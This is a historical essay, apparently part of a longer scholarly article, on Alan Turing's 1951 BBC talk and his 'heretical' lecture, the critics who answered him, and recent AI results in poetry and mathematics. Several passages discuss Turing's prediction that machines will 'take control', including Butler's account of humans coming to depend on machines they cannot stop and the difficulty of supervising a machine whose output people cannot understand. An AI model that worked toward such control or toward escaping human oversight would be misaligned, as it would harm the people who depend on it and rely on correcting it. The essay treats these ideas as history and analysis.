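Turing's broadcast was the third of five talks under the title "Automatic Calculating Machines". Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, works from the BBC's transcripts because no recordings survive. Hartree spoke on 5 May, Newman on 8 May, Williams on 2 June and Maurice Wilkes, who had designed the Cambridge computer EDSAC, on 5 June. Each had about twenty minutes. The BBC repeated Turing's talk on 3 July. Sara Turing recalls in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a reprinted chapter of her book about her son, that she heard the recording at his house while he "stoutly refused to join me", but that he found the courage to listen to the repeat.

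The series went out on the Third Programme, the BBC's radio service for serious music, literature and talks, set up in 1946. In 1949 a typical programme had about 90,000 listeners. The producer, T. S. Gregory, was a former Methodist minister who had become a Roman Catholic, and his main interests were philosophy and theology. He seems to have left the speakers alone. Wilkes told Jones that Gregory had asked him only to change how he pronounced certain words. But Gregory had his own idea of what the series was about. In his announcement for the repeat of Hartree's talk, he promised five talks on "the history and theory of thinking mechanisms", although Hartree had used his talk to deny that the machines think.

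Hartree was continuing an argument he had begun in 1946, before the quarrel. He said that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking", and he quoted Lovelace as if she had written that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order. Newman replied three days later that her dictum should be taken "with some reserve", because a program of moderate length can lead to calculations that its own author cannot predict. Turing agreed with Newman and drew a comparison with planting a seed, where "the plant comes up whether one understands or not". Jefferson and Polanyi had no part in the series, and Hartree was the only critic Turing named.

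Most of the broadcast defends a conditional claim, that if any machine can fairly be called a brain, then any digital computer can. Someone would only have to program the computer to calculate what the other machine would do. Turing was open about what this assumes:

- The brain must be the sort of machine whose behaviour people could in principle predict by calculation. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules this out.
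- The computer must be fast enough and have enough storage. Turing thought it would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer.
- Somebody must find the right program. Turing compared this to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to write on it.

Turing still thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell it from a man.

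Turing left what he called the irrational arguments until last. He said many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine "simply because they do not like the idea". A machine might think "more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines "in a subservient position", for example by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would "as a species, feel greatly humbled". In theory the pig or the rat might supersede us too, but nobody worries about that because we have lived with both for so long without their getting much cleverer. The "new danger" was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and he said it was "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

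Turing's limit of a thousand years for machines to outthink people looks cautious beside his forecast of fifty for the typed conversation. The two figures are compatible because a machine could answer questions like a man without outthinking him, and the thousand years was only an outer limit. He did not tell his radio audience that people would lose control. He mentioned switching off the power to say that it would not save our pride, and he did not discuss whether a cleverer machine would let anyone do so.

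Turing's explanation of the opposition did not fit everyone. Martin Armstrong, who reviewed the talk in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*, wrote that he too disliked the idea of a thinking machine, but because he thought it rested on "a misuse of words", not because it frightened him. Jefferson had made a similar complaint when he said that talk of thinking valves made him despair of language. Turing's remark that people find the prospect unpleasant did not answer that complaint.

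### The lecture to the '51 Society

Much less is certain about the heretical lecture. The Turing Archive describes it as a lecture to the '51 Society at Manchester, "c. 1951", and does not mention radio. But according to Copeland, *The '51 Society* was a radio programme that the BBC produced in Manchester for its Home Service and named after the year it began. Each week a guest gave a talk and a panel discussed it. The regular panel members included Newman, Polanyi and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician in Newman's department who had worked with Turing during the war.

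Hilton told Copeland this in an interview in June 2001, some fifty years later. When Copeland first published his edition of the lecture in 1999, he titled it "A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts", so he probably did not yet think that the lecture had been broadcast. Two facts give Hilton's account some support. The series certainly existed, and a later programme in it was the BBC's *National Superiority and Inferiority* (1958), a 45-minute discussion for listeners in the north of England. Copeland also prints the lecture with the permission of both the BBC and Turing's estate, which suggests that the BBC had some claim to the text.

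On the other hand, Jones writes that none of the five speakers in the 1951 series broadcast again on the BBC about computers, except for Turing and Newman in a discussion in January 1952. The lecture is also missing from Jones's later list of such broadcasts, but that list covers only programmes whose texts survive, and the BBC's archive lacks transcripts of some programmes in the '51 Society series. A broadcast still seems more likely than not, though Copeland gives no date for one.

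The doubt about whether the lecture was broadcast leaves the order of the two talks uncertain. If the society took its name from the programme, Turing cannot have spoken to it before 1951. His mother, Sara, called the talk of 15 May his "first broadcast". If she was right and the lecture was also on the radio, the lecture came later, and its prediction of machine control went further than anything he had said in May. If the lecture was never on the radio, it may have come first, which would mean Turing left his most alarming prediction out of a talk to a national audience. Without a broadcast, only the people in the room heard the prediction, and nobody could read it until Sara Turing printed the lecture in 1959.

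Turing began with the saying "You cannot make a machine to think for you", which he called a commonplace and did not attribute to anyone. He then described a machine that could learn. It would have no hands or feet, would play chess, Go and perhaps bridge, and would converse through a typewriter keyboard. It would keep a chronological list of everything it had said or heard and every move it had made. It would also keep what he called "indexes of experiences", an idea that Copeland finds nowhere else in Turing's writings. One index might list words with the times they had come up. The machine would choose what to do by looking up what it had done in similar situations and whether the outcomes had been good or bad. A schoolmaster would reward and punish it with two keys that stood for pleasure and pain.

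Turing wanted to prevent cheating, because it would be easy to arrange a machine's lessons so that they built it into a form somebody had intended all along. He said this would be "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". His own 1948 experiment had come close to it, since he had worked out a machine's table of behaviour and then trained it entry by entry. In the lecture he therefore proposed a schoolmaster who had no detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. A mechanic could repair the machine, or return it to an earlier state if it had gone wrong, but could not teach it. Turing meant this division of roles as a check on the mechanic's honesty, not as a way to run the early experiments. It is a much better answer to Hartree than the 1948 experiment, because nobody would have planned the result. It also means that the person who formed the machine's character would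 not know how the machine worked.

Turing then asked his audience to assume, "for the sake of argument", that such machines were possible, and to consider the consequences. He said that anyone who built them would meet great opposition, "unless we have advanced greatly in religious toleration" since Galileo's time. Intellectuals would also object, fearing for their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, as they would have plenty to do in keeping their intelligence up to the machines' standard. He expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" quite soon after people first built them. The machines would not die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He concluded that people would "therefore" have to expect "the machines to take control" sooner or later, much as Butler had imagined in *Erewhon*.

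In Copeland's text of this passage, the intellectuals will also be busy "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". The version that the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed in 1996 lacks these words. Somebody added them by hand to a typist's copy, with a note in the margin that they came from Turing's own typescript. They make the joke funnier and darker, because people who struggle to understand a machine's output are badly placed to supervise it.

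Turing did not give enough support for his "therefore". Machines that learn, never die and teach one another might well become much cleverer than people. But the machine he had just described could only type, so however clever it became, it would control nothing until somebody acted on its advice.

### What was new in 1951

The parts of the takeover remarks differ a good deal in age:

| Remark in the 1951 talks | Turing before June 1949 | In the quarrel, 1949 to 1950 | Verdict |
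|---|---|---|---|
| Machines might supersede us, as the pig or the rat might | 1948: another animal species might supersede us | 1950: man may lose his "commanding position" | Older than the quarrel |
| Religious intolerance will meet the builders, as in Galileo's day | 1948: "Promethean irreverence" | Jefferson and Trethowan raise religion; Turing cites Galileo in 1950 | Older theme, later example |
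| Intellectuals will fear for their jobs | 1947: the "masters" will resist being replaced | 1950: intellectual people most want to feel superior | Older than the quarrel |
| Machines will converse with one another | No clear forerunner | June 1949: another machine will better appreciate a machine's sonnet | Possibly from the quarrel |
| Turing can offer no "grain of comfort" about human traits | In part, 1948 | Jefferson lists what no mechanism could feel | Largely from the quarrel |
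| A machine that makes mistakes can get round the argument from Gödel | 1947 and 1948 | Polanyi's paper and the October seminar | Older than the quarrel |
| Machines will take control, as in *Erewhon* | 1947: machines will take over jobs, with no mention of Butler | Trethowan cites Butler; a medical editorial denies that machines will "rule their makers" | Unsettled |

In 1948 Turing had compared machines with animals to show that a disagreeable prospect can still be possible. In the 1951 broadcast he used rival species for a new purpose, citing the pig and the rat to indicate how near the danger was. He seems to have chosen these animals because the comparison was unflattering, and Gonçalves takes them as a jab at our sense of superiority. None of Turing's Manchester critics had raised the comparison, so the quarrel does not help to explain it.

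The remark about Galileo is more closely connected to the events of 1949. Turing had expected religious objections since 1948, and in 1949 Trethowan publicly asked scientists to disown him. The lecture reflects that change by comparing the builder of thinking machines to Galileo, whom the Church put on trial. But Turing had also used Galileo in the 1950 paper, to show how weak arguments from scripture look once people know more, so he may simply have reused a familiar example.

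Turing was gentler about jobs in the lecture than he had been in 1947. He had said then that the machine would replace its masters, who would talk "gibberish" to protect themselves. In the lecture he told intellectuals that they would probably keep busy, though in a humbler role. On 30 April 1951, two weeks before Turing's broadcast, Norbert Wiener warned on the Third Programme of factories that would make a few people rich while their former workers had no jobs. Jones calls Wiener the only broadcaster he knows of who recognised that the new computers might raise social issues. This overlooks the end of Turing's talk, although Turing was worried about the standing of the whole species and Wiener about labourers' wages. Turing cannot have taken the theme of jobs from Wiener, because he had already used it in 1947.

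The idea that machines would converse with one another is more likely to have come out of the quarrel. In his 1947 lecture and 1948 report, Turing discussed how a machine might learn from people, and he stressed that it would need human contact. He first suggested in public that machines might interact with one another when he told *The Times* that a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated by another machine. That was a joke about an audience for poetry, which is quite different from machines sharpening one another's wits, but the 1951 lecture takes the same idea seriously. If machines can learn from one another, they no longer depend on a human teacher, and the teacher's influence over them will fade.

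Jefferson's influence is plainest in the part of the broadcast right after Turing describes the danger. Turing said that speakers on the subject customarily offered "a grain of comfort" by saying that no machine could ever imitate some particularly human characteristic. His examples were writing good English, being "influenced by sex-appeal" and smoking a pipe. Jefferson had said in the Lister Oration that no mechanism could be "charmed by sex", and Turing had copied that sentence into his 1950 paper. Many of Turing's listeners may have heard the argument from Jefferson himself, because the BBC had broadcast a version of "The Mind of Mechanical Man" on the Third Programme on 14 September 1949.

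Like Jefferson, the physicist Donald MacKay offered such comfort. In a June 1950 talk on the same service, quoted by Jones, he said that a computer's opinions are "not its own" and that it "lacks imagination". So Turing was right to call the practice customary, and he was answering more people than his Manchester critics.

A listener who had just heard that machines might outthink people could have replied that machines would always lack something and so never really rival us. In this passage Turing refused to say so, because he believed that "no such bounds can be set". He hoped that nobody would put much effort into making copies of features such as the shape of the human body, which he thought would have the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers. But he wanted people to try to make a thinking machine, because he thought trying would help us find out how we think ourselves. He mentioned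 this benefit close to the danger but did not weigh them against each other.

In the lecture, Turing stated the argument from Gödel much as Polanyi would have. He said that however a machine is built, there will be cases where it gives no answer but a mathematician could. This concedes more than his 1950 paper, where he pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. He then sharpened his old reply, arguing that the danger of making mistakes is "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit on an entirely new method, and that the most reliable people do not usually find new methods.

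Turing added a condition that may well have come partly from the seminar. The machine's true statements had to come often enough to make it worth listening to, and some of them had to be "new and very interesting". Producing every true statement eventually was not enough, because a machine that prints all possible statements does that, and its verdicts are worthless. Newman had asked in October 1949 whether a machine could do anything radically new, or could have written Gödel's original paper. Turing's condition addresses that question better than anything he had written in 1947 or 1948. If Hilton remembered the panel correctly, Newman and Polanyi may have been there to hear it.

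### Where Turing got *Erewhon*

The case that the quarrel influenced Turing's 1951 remarks depends on the order of the documents. Turing did not mention Butler in the 1947 lecture or the 1948 report. On 14 June 1949 Trethowan cited Butler's Erewhonians against him in *The Times*. Turing listed *Erewhon* in the bibliography of his 1950 paper, and in about 1951 he cited it for the way machines would take control. Trethowan had said that people with opinions like Turing's ought to be guarding themselves against the machines, and the 1951 remark makes sense as an answer that they should, in effect, expect the machines to win.

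But Turing had probably known the novel for about twenty years. His mother wrote that in his late teens he was particularly fond of *The Pickwick Papers* and *Erewhon*, and that *Erewhon* "possibly set him to think about" building an intelligent machine. The second part is only her guess. The heretical lecture, which she printed in the same book and which ends by naming Butler's *Erewhon*, may also have affected her memory of what he read. The 1950 paper partly supports her account, since Mr Pickwick appears in its imaginary examination and none of Turing's critics seems to have prompted the reference. If she was right about *Pickwick*, she was probably right about *Erewhon* too.

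Turing also had a friend who was an expert on Butler, the literary critic P. N. Furbank, whom he later chose as his literary executor. They met at the end of the summer of 1948, the year Cambridge University Press published Furbank's study of Butler, and they probably talked about Butler's machines. Furbank is an unlikely source for the comparison with another species in Turing's 1948 report, because Turing wrote the report that same summer. But Furbank could easily have reminded Turing of the novel before 1950, with no help from Trethowan.

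The exact chapter numbers in Turing's bibliography suggest that he had Butler's novel in front of him. His wrong date, 1865, may also be evidence of this. In a preface to later editions, Butler explained that he had rewritten his original essay on machines for a London paper in 1865, and Turing may have taken the date from there. If so, he went back to the novel while writing his paper and did not rely on what he remembered from his youth. Either Trethowan's letter or a conversation with Furbank could have prompted him to reread it.

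Butler's chapters also explain how machines could take control, which Turing left out of the lecture. Butler's fictional Erewhonian author argues that people come to depend on their machines, without any revolt, until the servant "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", and that people would then suffer terribly if they stopped looking after the machines. A machine that can only type could take control in this way. People would let it think for them, which is impossible according to the saying at the start of the lecture, and would then find that they could not manage without it. Turing may have meant the reference loosely, but dependence fits the machine in his lecture much better than rebellion does.

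Two more of the 1951 remarks have parallels in the same chapters. Butler's fictional author contrasts the rapid progress of machines over a few hundred years with the slow progress of animals and plants, much as Turing did with the pig and the rat. He also imagines a day when machines will hear for themselves and have a language as intricate as ours. In the sentence that historians quote, Trethowan mentioned only the machines' "possible hostility". If Turing took the other ideas from *Erewhon*, he took them from the book itself rather than from Trethowan, whatever had brought it to mind.

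Dated evidence that Turing read or discussed Butler before June 1949 would show that he did not need Trethowan to introduce him to Butler's work. It could be a library record from his school or college, a letter to Furbank, or his own dated copy of the novel. Even so, the letter to *The Times* might still have reminded him of the book. A cutting of that letter among his papers, or a draft of the 1950 paper in which he replied to it, would be strong evidence of the quarrel's influence. A transcript of the panel's discussion after the heretical lecture would also help, since Turing might have explained the reference if somebody asked about it. Until such evidence turns up, the most likely account is that Turing already knew *Erewhon* and that Trethowan gave him a reason to cite it.

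### The idea, the audience and the tone

Historians have mostly asked how serious the takeover remarks were, but their answers also imply something about where the remarks came from. Copeland calls them a vision of the future that is "now hackneyed" and "comic-strip stuff", though he grants that they show how well Turing understood the potential of a universal machine. If he is right, the remarks combine Turing's mathematics of 1936 with a popular image, and neither came from Jefferson or Polanyi. The image was available by November 1946, when English newspapers brought up Frankenstein in writing about electronic brains. But Turing cited a particular book, and its argument about dependence is subtler than the popular image.

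The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks that Turing was following Butler and gently mocking the fear of out-of-control machines, though she allows that the mockery had a serious side. Turing could have met this fear in Trethowan's letter, but he had already met it by 1948, when he reported that everyone who admitted that humans could have intellectual rivals thought the prospect very disagreeable.

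Gonçalves reads the remarks as satire on intellectuals who wanted to keep their power, and traces the same argument through every year from 1947 to 1951. That continuity is the best evidence that the quarrel did not supply the main idea. The evidence is strong for the remarks about rivals and jobs but weaker for those about control, which Turing does not seem to have predicted before 1951. Gonçalves also thinks Turing wanted to humble a particular class of people and not the human race. In the broadcast, however, Turing said that we should feel humbled "as a species", and most people had no intellectual privileges to lose.

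The quarrel probably did more to bring Turing his audiences. Hartree told BBC listeners on 5 May 1951 that he understood Turing would be speaking about whether computers think, so the question was already Turing's subject. He had publicly taken it up in his interview with *The Times* and his paper in *Mind*, both of which the quarrel had helped to bring about. The BBC might still have invited him just because he had worked on computers, as it invited Williams and Wilkes. Either Newman or Polanyi could have suggested him as a guest to the '51 Society, though Copeland does not say who did.

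Turing's mocking tone predated the quarrel. In 1947 he had been just as rude about the masters of the computer, to an audience that included some of them. His attitude to reassurance did change. In 1950 he had at least joked about consoling people who dreaded thinking machines, but a year later he told radio listeners that he could offer no comfort. In between, he had worked through the list of things that Jefferson said no machine could do and found nothing that he believed would keep people safely ahead.

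It is harder to tell how much of the prediction of control came from the quarrel, because Turing already held most of the ideas behind it by 1948. He believed that machines could learn, that they could change until their makers no longer understood them, and that they might become our intellectual rivals. But he had not said in public who would then be in charge. Trethowan's letter and the *British Medical Journal*'s editorial both raised that question in June 1949, and Turing did not answer either of them at the time. The last sentence of the heretical lecture reads very much like his answer, although he may have reached it independently by reading *Erewhon*.

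## What became of the quarrel after 1951

None of Turing's Manchester opponents is known to have answered his prediction that machines would take control. Jefferson, Polanyi and the philosopher Wolfe Mays all published or lectured on machines and minds in the 1950s, but they kept to the older question of whether machines can think. Their silence is partly excusable, since Turing's lecture "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" was not published until 1959. But Polanyi may have heard it as a member of the '51 Society's panel, and all three could have heard the milder warning in Turing's May 1951 radio broadcast.

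### Jefferson's second thoughts

Jefferson stayed on good terms with Turing. When the Royal Society elected Turing in March 1951, Jefferson sent him a joke based on his old argument about feeling. He wrote that he trusted "all your valves are glowing with satisfaction" and sending messages that seemed to mean pleasure, and added, "don't be deceived!"

Turing and Jefferson argued in public once more. The producer of Turing's first BBC talk thought he spoke "quite naturally and unaffectedly", and the BBC invited him back for a discussion with Newman, Jefferson and Braithwaite. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* reports that they recorded it in London on 10 January 1952, and that Turing was paid 20 guineas plus expenses. In the published text, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing says it will be at least 100 years before a machine stands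 any chance in the imitation game with no questions barred. Jefferson ends by saying it would be fun to hear a discussion "between two machines on why human beings think that they think". He meant this as a joke, though Turing had given conversation between machines as a reason to expect them to take control. Turing told a friend afterwards that Jefferson had been "rather disappointing".

A month later Jefferson conceded much more. On Tuesday 12 February he gave the last of three public lectures at Manchester on "The Workings of the Human Mind". Notes of the lecture survive among Polanyi's papers. Blum, who prints them, thinks Polanyi typed them, because some of the mistakes look like a non-native speaker's. The notes are dated the 11th, which is probably another mistake.

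According to the notes, Jefferson said that machines solve chess problems, though one had taken 15 minutes over a problem that a man solves in a few seconds. That machine was almost certainly running a program by Dietrich Prinz of Ferranti, which had solved its first problem at Manchester in November 1951. When people told the machine to discard everything but the solution, it answered almost immediately, and Jefferson called this learning. That is a low standard for learning, because a machine that keeps one answer has not become better at chess. He concluded that what the machine does "can be called thinking – of a sort", and explained that people make this reservation because they fear that humans might be considered mere machines. The note-taker next wrote, "But it is thinking."

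In 1949 Jefferson had said that talk of thinking valves made him despair of language. He now also said that the structure and functions of the brain are "all mechanical". He added that a machine is as clever as the program people give it, much as a person is as clever as his teaching. Turing had been comparing machines with pupils since 1947.

Jefferson now drew the line at originality: "The human mind can evolve something new, the machine can't." He granted that a machine's results sometimes surprise people, but said these people always find that they had just overlooked something they could have thought of in advance. This objection is much closer to Hartree's than to the sonnet passage. It is also too strict, because by the same standard Gödel's theorem was not new. The theorem follows from principles that logicians already accepted, and any of them could in theory have thought of it.

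The notes are not a reliable record of exact wording. Machines are "excellent in mathematics" in one place and "bad at maths" in another. Emotion hardly comes up, except when someone in the audience asked about music. The only danger in the notes is that people might start to think of people as machines, which Jefferson had already worried about in the Lister Oration.

Turing spent much of his last few years on mathematical biology and died in June 1954. In his December letter to Turing's mother, Jefferson compared Turing to Shelley, called him childlike and unconventional, and wrote that his genius "flared because he had never quite grown up". Jefferson meant this kindly, but it treats Turing's opinions as a matter of temperament. Turing had done much the same when he put his critics' objections down to pride, and neither explanation shows who was right.

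Jefferson's last comment on the subject was a postscript he added to the oration in 1960, quoted in the bibliography entry for *The mind of mechanical man*. He called Turing "my friend and most ingenious mathematical colleague", but said Turing had "believed passionately" that computers "had all but solved at once" the difficulties of mind and brain. This was unfair to Turing, who had admitted in 1950 that his positive arguments were weak and in 1951 that the right program would be very hard to find. Jefferson could have read the heretical lecture by 1960, but in the quoted part of the postscript he recalled only the joke about sonnets.

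### Polanyi and the person who relies on the machine

Polanyi, too, remained friendly. He inscribed an offprint of his 1950 paper "Scientific Beliefs" to Turing "with best thanks". He then published his side of the argument in "The Hypothesis of Cybernetics", a three-page comment in a philosophy journal. Mullins (2023), in *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"*, dates the comment to 1951 and Blum dates it to 1952, probably because the journal's volume covered parts of both years. Mullins finds that the comment reuses the ideas Polanyi had prepared for the October seminar. Polanyi maintained that it is "logically fallacious" to speak of eliminating every informal element from a system of proof.

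In 1954 Polanyi extended this to all machines in a lecture at the University of Chicago. The text was lost until researchers recently found it in the archives of his brother, the economist Karl Polanyi, and the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* devoted a forum to it. Polanyi argued that a machine's operating principles describe only how it works when it works properly. A patent for a steam engine explains how steam drives the piston, but explaining why a boiler burst requires physics and chemistry. A machine therefore always involves somebody's idea of what it is for. In another lecture of the period, which Mullins also quotes, Polanyi said he could speak of a machine's purpose only if he shared it or thought someone else could reasonably have it.

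In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi called a machine "an instrument of a person who relies on it". In a footnote he dismissed the imitation game, saying that Turing had replaced the question about thinking with an experimental one, whether a machine could "deceive us as to its own nature" as successfully as a person could. Deception is part of the game, but Polanyi's description leaves out the oral examination, which tests whether the witness understands a poem by having it explain its choice of words.

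Polanyi came nearer than Jefferson to the question of control, though he did not discuss it. Defining a machine as somebody's instrument settles only what to call it, even though the definition seems to imply that a machine could never be in charge. Butler's machines in *Erewhon* gain power because people rely on them, until nobody can stop. Polanyi's person "who relies on it" fits that story, but Polanyi did not ask what happens when the reliance becomes too great to give up. He also left no obvious place for a machine that pursues a goal nobody shares, except as one that has gone wrong.

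Polanyi's approach still has defenders. In *Knowing your robot*, Heder (2026) argues that current debates about what robots can know, and about their moral status, repeat the distorted picture of the person that Polanyi was responding to in the 1950s.

### Mays and Frankenstein

Mays wrote the longest reply to Turing of anyone at the October seminar. He later recalled that Gilbert Ryle, the editor of *Mind*, had asked for it in the summer of 1950, to print beside Turing's paper, and had then rejected it as too polemical. Another journal published it as *Can Machines Think?* (Mays 1952). Mays placed Turing's interview of June 1949 "about a year ago", so he had probably written most of the article before Turing gave either of the 1951 talks, which would explain why it doesn't answer them.

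Jefferson never replied to Turing's charge of solipsism, but Mays did so in the article. He argued that a person can be directly aware of his own states and still have indirect knowledge of other people's minds, and need not be certain of either. Jefferson therefore did not have to choose between solipsism and the imitation game. Mays took Jefferson to be claiming that creative people write poems because of what they think and feel, even though the same words might also come from a bank of relays or a regiment of monkeys at typewriters. He gave the example of a man who picks the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin into the racing page, and so gets the right answer without using any judgment.

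The example works only for a single race. If the man picked the winner every year and could explain each choice, the pin would no longer be a believable explanation. Turing's oral examination was meant to supply that kind of evidence. Mays could still fairly insist that good answers do not show that the witness feels anything.

Mays also wrote of "the paradoxical Frankenstein nature of the machine-mind". He meant that the concept combined parts that do not belong together, since he thought a mind was private by definition and a machine by definition had no private life. Some later readers have taken the phrase as a picture of Turing as a reckless scientist, but Mays did not mention the creature turning on its maker. He did make fun of Turing when he wrote of a "mechanical necromancer", but there he was discussing a machine that could enjoy strawberries and cream.

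Mays's use of *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", is stranger. In the play, the robots rise up and exterminate mankind. Mays used it to discuss definitions. He recommended the word "robot" and mentioned the two robots who develop inner lives at the end, but he did not mention the uprising.

Mays came closest to the issue when he denied that a machine is "something superior to the men and women who design and construct it". He called it an inferior sort of animal, borrowing the American critic Lewis Mumford's description of a machine as a minor organism with "a single set of functions". That is true of a loom, but Turing had proved with his universal machine that one machine need not be limited to a single set of functions. Mays also suspected that computers were reaching a limit of size, and joked about one as large as the Empire State Building and powered by Niagara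 Falls. Engineers avoided that limit by making the parts smaller.

Mays did express a fear for the future in his last paragraph. Once the ideas of cybernetics reached "the lower grades of the Civil Service", officials might treat people as mechanical objects, and a dictatorship like the one in George Orwell's *1984* might regard them as "inefficient digital computers". Jefferson had hinted at this in 1949, and Trethowan had asked whether the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions. In all three cases the danger comes from human rulers with a low view of human beings, whereas Turing had predicted that machines would take control.

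In December 1956, Mays gave a BBC talk that he regarded as a reply to Turing. According to Jones, Mays began with the badge from a cybernetics congress in Belgium, which showed a robot goose-stepping. His main point was that a machine learns by reducing its errors gradually, whereas a person's errors may drop suddenly, as if from insight. Jones answers that much human learning has no such moment. A student of French, for example, gets better at the genders of nouns even though there is no insight to be had about them.

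### From a newspaper interview to the £50 note

Turing's interview with *The Times* has stayed in public view much longer than any of the replies. In June 2021 the Bank of England issued a £50 note with his portrait and his remark that the machine was "only a foretaste of what is to come". Turing was shocked to see the article in 1949, and his critics thought it irresponsible or not quite serious.

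The Bank chose the safest sentence in the interview, one that could refer to almost any new technology when read alone. Few people who handle the note can know that Turing went on to say that machines might eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms. Willard McCarty, whose question McGann and Rovira were answering that August, also quoted the remark about sonnets and asked readers to notice it. He wondered whether the sentence on the note was a deliberate allusion. It reminded Jerome McGann of a line by the Scottish poet Thomas Campbell, "And coming events cast their shadows before". St Paul's "a shadow of things to come" is at least as close, though Turing may have had neither in mind.

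### Can readers tell a machine's poem from a poet's?

In 1949 nobody could test whether a machine's verse would pass for a poet's. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested this in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024). They chose ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT 3.5 write five poems in the style of each. They used the first poems it produced rather than picking the best. Each of 1,634 people read ten poems, five by one of the poets and five imitations, and said which were which. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

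In a second experiment, 696 other people rated the poems and on average gave the machine's poems higher marks for overall quality, rhythm and beauty. Poems got lower marks when the researchers said a machine had written them. Porter and Machery think the imitations were simpler and easier to follow, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence.

So Turing was right that one could not draw the line at sonnets, if the line is what ordinary readers can detect. He had joked that another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet, but people liked the imitations very well, though most of them seldom read poetry. Jefferson had expected his toy tortoise to deceive credulous people but disappoint another tortoise. Here the other tortoise would be a practising poet or a critic who knew the author's work, and the experiment does not show how such a judge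 would do. It also used a model that is now several generations old, so it is a poor guide to the best verse machines can write today.

### Newman's question in 2026

Newman asked in October 1949 whether a machine could do anything radically new, such as produce Gödel's original paper. Current models were trained on text that includes Gödel's proof, so a fairer test is an open problem, which has no known solution to copy. Gödel was also working on an open problem. Hilbert had asked in 1928 for a proof that arithmetic is complete, and Gödel showed that no such proof is possible.

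AI systems have now solved many such problems. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse", djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so the AI results were not mostly products of a mechanical search for counterexamples.

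A recent multiplication algorithm also bears on Jefferson's claim that people could always have thought of a machine's result in advance. The method taught at school takes roughly n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers, or a million million steps if each has a million digits. In 1971 the German mathematicians Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible method takes about n log n steps, which is around 20 million for the same numbers. According to Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in "The Mathocalypse", OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm on 6 October that needs very slightly fewer. Specialists had not simply overlooked this saving. David Harvey, who had reached n log n with Joris van der Hoeven in 2019, writes in a note on OpenAI's algorithm (October 2026) that people widely believed n log n to be the best possible.

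People still contribute to some of this work, though their share can be small. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network. Aaronson (November 2026), in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

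The answer to Newman's question is therefore yes, as far as it concerns finding "an original set of syntheses" that solves a problem. It is less clear how well machines choose problems. djbinder ranked questions by how often mathematicians had written about them, so people had already decided which ones mattered. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

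None of this shows whether a machine can meet Jefferson's demand that it write "because of thoughts and emotions felt". A reader can judge a poem and a mathematician can check a proof without learning whether the machine felt anything while producing it. Porter and Machery's readers rated a poem lower when they believed a machine had written it, so many people apparently share Jefferson's sense that the source of a poem matters, but their preference is not evidence about what goes on inside the machine.
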